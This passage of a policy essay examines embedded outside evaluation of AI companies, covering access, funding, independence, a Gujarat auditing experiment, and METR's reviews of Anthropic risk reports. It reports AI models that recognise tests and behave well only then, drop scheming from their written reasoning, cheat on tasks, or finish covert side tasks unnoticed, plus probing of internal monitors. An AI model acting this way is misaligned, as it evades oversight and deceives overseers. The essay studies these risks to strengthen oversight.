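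| Publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

### Why testing only the finished model is too late

Apollo Research has reasons besides incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in to oppose testing only a nearly finished model. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and in that time a misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. The finished model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

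*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that this awareness of tests can grow during training. While OpenAI was training its o3 model by reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming can also appear partway through training and then vanish because the model has learned to leave them out of its written reasoning. A tester who saw only the final version might conclude that the model had never shown any.

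This is a strong argument for early access, but a weaker one for working in the company's offices. A company could send intermediate versions of a model to outside testers, or run the testers' own experiments on them, which Apollo has suggested as a first step. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely, but prefer on-site work, partly because remote evaluators need login credentials that someone might steal. This is a realistic worry, since METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though only for models that were already public.

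On-site work helps most when evaluators need to examine the company's own procedures. METR first tried it in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the company's infrastructure.

### Who selects the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that decides case by case when to invite a review may do so mainly when it expects a good result. A company that chooses its reviewer can also pick a lenient one, or one with little expertise in the weakest part of the assessment.

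OpenAI also approves the individual reviewers. According to Transluce, it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These concerns are legitimate when outsiders will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use the screening to keep out a known critic. Such misuse would be harder if the company had to give the evaluator a written reason for each rejection and the evaluator could publish the number of rejections.

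The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. OpenAI has done the first of these, but its four assessors mostly cover separate subjects, so few of their findings will overlap enough to compare. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

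### Who pays

The forum's letter rules out payment that depends on the findings. It also says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and need funding that will continue even if their report is unflattering.

METR and Transluce meet the first condition because neither takes a fee. Goodfire faces a different danger, the possibility of being bought by a company it evaluates. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but an evaluator's owners might find it hard to ignore the chance of another offer while their staff write about the potential buyer.

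Accenture is a harder case because it also sells services built around Claude, the model it will help evaluate. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which could pay for far more evaluators than the nonprofits have. But the two companies were already commercial partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude.

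Accenture therefore seems to fail the forum's test. It may pass Anthropic's own test of financial and operational independence, since a firm of Accenture's size could survive losing Anthropic. But it would still have something to lose from a damaging report on a product its consultants recommend to clients. Anthropic can reasonably use Accenture for extra testing, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a model is safe.

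### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers left 240 factories under the old system, chosen at random, and changed four things for the other 233:

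1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory had no choice.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings at the same factories (back-checks).
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

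The researchers also made back-checks at factories that still chose their own auditors, to see how honest the old system was. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if auditors wrote down whatever number would let the factory pass.

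Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

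The experiment assigned factories at random, so it provides much stronger evidence than most research on auditing. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together.

### How far the result carries over to AI

An AI company that picks its own evaluator is in a similar position to a Gujarati factory when factories chose their own auditors. The evaluator knows that the company will decide whether to invite it back, so the company can influence it without bribes or threats. But several features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to copy in AI evaluation.

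Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. Many firms could measure soot, but only a handful of organisations can assess whether a frontier model is scheming, and each has its own specialty. Choosing at random between a biology laboratory and a group that studies deception would often pick the wrong reviewer. A company could still draw at random from the two or three evaluators qualified for a given job, or let someone else choose among them.

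Back-checks work best when an audit contains many separate measurements. Suppose an auditor falsifies 20 readings, and each has an independent 10% chance of a back-check. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the whole assessment depends on one doubtful judgement, there is only a 10% chance that it will be examined under the same policy. Engineers can also agree on a chimney's emissions, whereas two honest evaluators may disagree about what a model's reasoning reveals. Back-checks would therefore suit test scores, counts of flagged incidents and claims about how much activity a monitor covers, but a company would do better to have a second evaluator examine every main judgement.

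The central pool would be easier to copy. AI companies could pay a levy to an outside fund, which could then pay the evaluators. But METR and Transluce already work without fees from the companies they assess, so a pool would do little to change their incentives. They do need access from the companies, and the fund could secure that only if the companies agreed, or the law required them, to admit whichever evaluator it sent.

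Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, and they presumably cut pollution because accurate audits made punishment more likely. More honest reports on AI models might have less effect if nobody with power acts on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists such inaction among the ways embedded evaluation could achieve little.

### What reviewers may see

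Phrases such as "deep access" can mean almost anything. Charnock and another group of colleagues tried to fix this earlier in 2026 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which proposes three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs | Minimal |
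| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees or changes some of the internals | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator has full access to the internals | Comprehensive |

The scale is useful for stating how thoroughly someone could have tested a model, but it was not designed for embedded work, in which evaluators also examine the company. For embedded work, Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to infrastructure (such as monitoring systems), people and documents, and recommend that evaluators combine all three so they can check one against another. For example, an incident log may show that a monitor raised an alarm, while the engineer on duty remembers that nobody read it until the following week.

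They also recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and receive anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. Anthropic's arrangement is close to this. At OpenAI, Transluce has access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Transluce will also review many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety case.

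Transluce will publish what further access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good term for an evaluator with limited access to insist on, because it gives the company a reason not to refuse.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a narrower subject but gives METR more freedom in its methods. It concerns misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model, the model's behaviour in training and the records of OpenAI's monitors. Using the largest run also limits cherry-picking, since OpenAI can't offer METR a small, well-behaved run instead.

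### Whom reviewers may talk to

Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site reviewers about worries they have not raised with management. They list this among the risks that companies see in hosting reviewers, but it is also one of the main reasons to host them.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts conversations between Apollo's staff and OpenAI's employees. NPR reports that OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. A worried engineer who isn't on the list therefore can't speak to Apollo's staff in confidence.

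A second rule covers how Apollo can use what it hears. Suppose an approved employee mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can check the logs for the gap and publish the claim if it finds it. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

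The second rule is defensible, because people misremember things and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. It will rarely block an important finding that is also recorded in writing. The approved list does more harm, because it can stop Apollo from hearing the remark at all. In its letter, the forum asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", and Anthropic describes speaking directly to employees as part of embedded evaluators' work.

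### OpenAI's promise and its programme

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's November programme provides considerably less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

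Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote in reply that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

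The lack of standards is a weak excuse for falling short of a fairly specific promise, particularly as Anthropic had given METR something close to it a month earlier. The claim that access will deepen is more credible, because Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as valuable work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. But he points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, which looks to him like a retreat from that pledge.

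### What reviewers may publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), but it can redact them. Amodei proposed that a company should be able to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

The commercial category needs the most scrutiny, because almost anything about how a frontier company trains its models could help a competitor. The right to redact has also been broader in practice than Amodei's list. For its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR agreed to let the company redact "any non-public information". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

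OpenAI's terms are similar in form. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since risks from internal use are a major reason for bringing evaluators inside. Transluce will at least give its complete report to the board-level Safety and Security Committee.

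Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency", Apollo's term for its right to explain the limits on its work, as an essential part of the pilot. An evaluator should probably give up almost anything else before this, because readers who don't know that half the evidence is missing can't discount the conclusion accordingly.

Some agreements might go further and let the company block a report. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause of this kind, under which the evaluator could still disclose that a review took place, when and for what purpose. The clause could persuade nervous companies to take part, but readers would soon learn to treat a review without a report as bad news. They couldn't tell an innocent company protecting a real secret from one with a dangerous model. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend a detailed public report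 at least every quarter, which the company can't block.

### How long reviewers stay and how the arrangement ends

A fixed review period is easy to plan, but it's hard to know in advance how long it should be. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. Early drafts of their report raised new questions, and OpenAI agreed to further visits that brought the total to six days. If OpenAI had refused, the reviewers would have had to publish with those questions unanswered.

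Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence because AI companies change their models and monitoring so often that a review soon goes out of date. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Evaluators who stay a long time may come to see things as the company does, as the New York Fed's examiners illustrate. To counter this, evaluators can rotate or have colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. The second option is more practical for a small organisation.

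Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if no money changes hands. Transluce's pilot has this weakness. It runs for six weeks, from early December to mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while the two organisations negotiate the fuller assessment. The remedy is to agree on the next round of access before the evaluator starts the first, and to let the company withdraw only for stated reasons, such as a security breach.

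Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they evaluate. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank for one year after supervising it. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest extending the ban to the company's competitors, which would also protect its trade secrets. They warn, however, that a wider ban could make evaluators harder to recruit.

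The agreement also has to address legal risks to both the evaluators and the company. The forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and Charnock and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The company's risk is that a court can demand an evaluator's records. An American court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators can promise to warn the company of any such demand where the law allows, but they can't promise to keep the records secret.

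### Is METR independent enough?

Much of this system depends on METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gyges argued in September 2026, just before this embedded work began, that METR lacked the distance, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

METR has made some unflattering disclosures about its distance from AI companies. Its employees have friends at these companies, and Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR drafted the text and approved the final version, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. The newer arrangements for editorial control are clearly better.

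METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in each report. METR names many of its donors, who include foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. But the list doesn't show which donors own shares in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman objects that the standard METR has adopted leaves such stakes undisclosed. Rules as strict as those for accountants would deal with this, but Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a frontier AI company, because so few people have the expertise.

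The complaint about staff is harder to answer. METR lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and six of them are at Anthropic. METR also has one assessment under way at OpenAI, with another tentatively agreed, and does its own research. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to hire more people, but experienced evaluators are scarce and AI companies compete to hire them.

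Gyges is also right about METR's limited authority. METR can't demand a document or delay a release, and Anthropic brought it in voluntarily. It can only publish its views, but its criticism of the February risk report shows that it will do so even when they are unwelcome to Anthropic. This makes METR a useful critic, but a much weaker check than an organisation that can stop a release.

METR's success could also lead both companies to rely on the same small group, and a blind spot at METR could then leave the same flaw undetected in both. A second evaluator with different methods would reduce that risk even if it were somewhat less skilled, as the arithmetic for two reviewers showed.

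### Assurance levels and a standards body

Readers also need to know how much confidence a completed review deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Auditors at the lowest level, AAL-1, examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The report recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

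Access levels describe what evaluators could look at, and assurance levels describe how far anyone can rely on their conclusions. The distinction matters when a company controls the evidence. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 depended mainly on facts that Anthropic supplied, so careful analysis could not have ruled out a misleading questionnaire.

Somebody would have to define these levels precisely and check that evaluators use them honestly. The AI Evaluator Forum has started with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR used it in May 2026, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. OpenAI's claim that no standards exist is therefore only partly true, though no standard is generally accepted and nobody can enforce one.

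Bak-Coleman thinks the AEF-1 standard is too weak to accept. He imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in their AI company, leaves to found an evaluation organisation with money from the same family backer, and then evaluates her company while she offers him a job at four times his salary. He says the standard's employment check would miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. These gaps look easy to close with a longer list of questions, asked again when the review ends, but disclosure can't fix the problem of evaluators hoping for future access.

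His criticism also bears on who should run a standards body. The forum's members are evaluators with ties to the AI industry, so they are writing rules for themselves. A body run by AI companies would have a more obvious conflict of interest. American accountants largely policed their own profession until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in response to the Enron scandal. The board requires audit firms to describe in writing, before accepting a client and every year afterwards, any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence.

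In its letter, the forum calls for its conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced", which leaves open how much power an AI standards body should have. A body that only published standards would make agreements easier to compare, but each company would still choose its own reviewer. If the body also held the evaluators' funding, assigned them to companies and repeated a sample of their tests, it would come close to the system that worked in Gujarat. The companies would first have to agree to admit evaluators they had not chosen.

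## Carrying out the review

Once the terms are settled, reviewers have to test an argument that they know much less well than the people who wrote it. The fullest published examples are reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR described how it worked in an appendix to that review and to two later ones. An organisation that combined the best practices from these reviews would follow nine steps.

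### Nine steps and how they go wrong

1. Fix the exact claim. The reviewers write down which models it covers, which harm, how unlikely the authors think the harm is, and on what date. Nobody can review "our models are safe". Without a written claim, the authors can retreat to a weaker one when the reviewers object, and neither side may notice.

2. Read the assessment before talking to its authors. Each reviewer reads it alone and marks every point where the argument fails to convince. The authors can explain most gaps in conversation, and a reviewer who has heard the explanation easily forgets that it isn't in the document. A few METR staff had commented informally on drafts before the official pilot review began. It would be safer to keep at least one reviewer away from early versions.

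3. List the assumptions on which the conclusion depends. For each one, the reviewers suppose that it is false and ask whether the conclusion would survive. This works only for assumptions that someone has noticed. Reviewers can find some of the others by comparing the assessment with the previous one and looking for assumptions that have dropped out.

4. Request evidence. Records that existed before the review are worth more than answers written for it, since nobody wrote them to satisfy a reviewer. The reviewers should keep a dated list of what they asked for, what they received and what the company refused. Otherwise they may gradually settle for whatever is easy to supply.

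5. Re-derive the most important figures, from raw data if possible. Repeating a calculation with the company's own inputs catches bad arithmetic but not bad inputs. In the pilot, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how far it had scaled up computation between models, and METR could not directly verify them.

6. Interview staff one at a time, before they see the company's official answers. Suppose one in ten of the relevant employees knows of a problem and would mention it. A single interview then has a 10% chance of uncovering it, while ten interviews have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Relying on volunteers is risky because employees with doubts may be the least willing to come forward.

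7. Write down the objections and rank them by weight. METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it adds real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the conclusion standing, and critical if it is likely to affect the conclusion. If the list is unranked, the authors can fix twenty small points and announce that they have dealt with most of the criticism.

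8. Take replies. The authors often have the missing evidence and simply left it out. But they may also satisfy the reviewers in private and leave the public argument as weak as before, or reword a sentence so that the objection no longer applies to it.

9. Publish a verdict that records what changed. Readers need to know how much correction the first draft required, because nobody may check the next assessment so closely. The reviewers should also say separately whether the document supports its conclusion and whether they believe the conclusion on other grounds.

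### Two reviews of the pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

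Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument and evidence. METR spent about ten weeks on its review.

METR made its most useful discovery by listing, near the start, the assumptions it expected to matter most and asking Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model directly on whether its written reasoning looked acceptable. Such training could make the reasoning look more innocent than it was, so innocent-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

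The internal team had a draft review ready soon after METR started work, so apparently neither the authors nor their colleagues had caught the mistake. Anthropic's staff answered with what they believed to be true, but they were wrong. A reviewer who only asks the company to confirm its assumptions will miss this sort of error, so it is worth asking how the company knows that the few most important ones are true.

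METR received the internal team's draft at an early stage. This probably saved time, but it makes the agreement between the two reviews weaker evidence, because METR formed its view knowing what the internal team thought. The two teams could have written their reviews separately and then exchanged them, with little extra work.

The interviews were the weakest part of the process. METR asked to speak to employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and also let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

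An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version has three significant and nine minor, some of them new. The remaining significant issues all concerned gaps in the reasoning:

- Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks, but Anthropic also relied on it for things that might be simple for a model, such as recognising a test.
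- The model's awareness of tests might have distorted Anthropic's alignment assessment more than Anthropic allowed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, including poisoning training data.

METR decided that none of these gaps changed the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That was reasonable in 2025, but it meant they would matter more with each stronger model.

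METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the public version. It checked whether they were narrow, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR found the redactions small and justified. The only ones that mattered to its conclusions concerned how Anthropic had ruled out large differences in ability between models, and Anthropic agreed to describe in general terms what it had removed.

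### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic sent METR its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR drafted a review in two weeks. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections.

One concern was that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. Some of METR's evidence came from its own tests, where it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models.

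METR also objected that Anthropic had not established a convincing upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey and made few predictions that a test could prove wrong.

METR also noticed that Anthropic had left out of the new report an assumption it had listed in the pilot report. Anthropic's case in the pilot had depended partly on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. A reviewer who read only the new report could easily have missed the omission.

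METR asked about more than two dozen points, and some of the answers changed its mind. For example, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training environments for any that rewarded power-seeking, and METR considered the published evidence about the scan a significant problem. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, but that staff had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue to minor.

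Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. In another answer, it later told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. This is the right way to treat a reassuring correction, because an error that exaggerates the danger is still evidence about how carefully the team checks its work.

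METR labelled several issues "resolved by private correspondence" instead of deleting them, so readers can see where the argument depends on something outside the document. METR often described the missing fact as well.

METR accepted the overall conclusion even though it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the assessment. METR explained that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

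A few weeks without incident after the model's release are good evidence that it lacks spectacular abilities, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity. This evidence also came too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model. A reviewer who had to give a verdict before the release would have had only Anthropic's evidence and the results of early tests.

Anthropic revised its report in response to the draft review, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR then published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the review of the original, because it describes the report as Anthropic submitted it (METR, 2026). This practice is useful for any reviewer, since publishing only the later review would have made Anthropic's original report look better than it was.

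### The survey of 16 employees

Two days after submitting those reviews for Anthropic's approval, METR began reviewing the section on automated research in the company's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on the survey that METR had already criticised, but this time METR obtained the survey questions.

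METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what was wrong with the survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

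The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. At the top of the survey, Anthropic told staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the company's next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Anthropic then followed up with the five people who had given higher answers, but apparently not with the others. According to Anthropic, some of the five had misunderstood the threshold, so it was reasonable to ask. But people who gave low answers could have misunderstood it too. Correcting mistakes in only one direction moves the result in that direction, even when nobody feels pressure to change an answer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and the summaries gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

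The follow-up also produced a counting error. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and in March METR repeated that all five had changed their answers. During the second review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR missed the error the first time because it accepted the company's summary of a figure that much of the argument relied on.

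Anthropic had argued that the model could not *fully* automate research. METR's broader objection was that this did not rule out the risk, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. By the autumn, the two organisations were arguing about this kind of partial speed-up.

METR wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had not had later evidence from its own tests and from public use of the model.

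METR's grading system worked badly here because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. A critical issue is one that makes the reviewer doubt the conclusion, and METR graded no issue as critical because outside evidence had already persuaded it that the conclusion was true. METR said that without that evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and might have graded some issues as critical. An executive who looked only for critical issues would have found none, although METR thought Anthropic had failed to make its case. Separate grades for the argument and the conclusion would prevent this.

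METR again published two versions. It removed two issues from the second because it expected Anthropic to mention the missing answer and describe the improvements as "modest". These corrections made the report more accurate but did not make the survey stronger evidence.

A reviewer who saw the questionnaire before Anthropic sent it out could have fixed the answer options in minutes. OpenAI came closer to this kind of early review with gpt-oss, its downloadable model, when it changed parts of its procedure after METR and other outsiders criticised its methods. Outsiders who comment on methods early should not be the only ones to review the finished assessment, because they would partly be checking their own advice.

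### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section in October, using only the report. They made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the misalignment section. A model can read a long argument quickly and might spot contradictions, but Claude was hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models were safe.

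The November review, of the section on automated research, caused a sharper disagreement. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a threshold if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the version of the policy in force since July compares the pace of research with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to it. Anthropic can reach the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

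Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so reviewers had to be careful about which version they were applying.

METR also read the private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated the factor implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

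Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its best estimate. The company also had reason to favour a lower figure, since it believed the estimate was probably too high, and a single indicator is not enough to establish how fast research is going overall. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research nearly that precisely.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true factor has a 90% chance of lying between 1.3 and 3, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centred on 1.97. The chance that the factor exceeds 2 is then about 48%. If the centre is 1.8 instead, to allow for Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high, the chance is still about 34%, so the factor could easily have exceeded 2 already, although the public was told it had not yet done so.

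Readers usually want a best estimate, but an early-warning threshold is meant to prompt precautions before anyone is certain. Anthropic's private sentence, which said it was plausible that the factor exceeded 2, would have been more useful to the public than the one it published. Outsiders could have noticed the difference only by reading both versions, which is a good argument for giving reviewers the private one.

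METR found that the July models posed little risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because a useful early warning comes while the danger is still small. METR disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company had come to a level at which its own policy called for more attention, but did not say that Anthropic was wrong about the risk.

Anthropic later changed its public position, writing in its November filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's results that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

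### The eleven-week assessment

METR's judgement about the July models drew on a much larger investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. According to Brinsa, the investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and interviews with researchers who could explain the numbers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

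METR could check Anthropic's reasoning from the data, but it neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models. Any error in the underlying test scores would therefore have carried over into METR's own estimate.

The investigation produced several figures that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR team's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not have surprised the team |
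| Combined benchmark scores, main analysis | About 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | No single estimate | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic staff's opinion of their own working speed | About 12 times | Informal poll |

The overall judgement is the most important. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on confidential evidence as well as benchmarks.

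The benchmark figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reviewer who had reported only the main analysis would have made the result look more certain than it was.

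The staff poll shows why reviewers should check what a number measures before they use it. Employees voted with emoji in the company's internal chat, and on average felt the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may show nothing useful.

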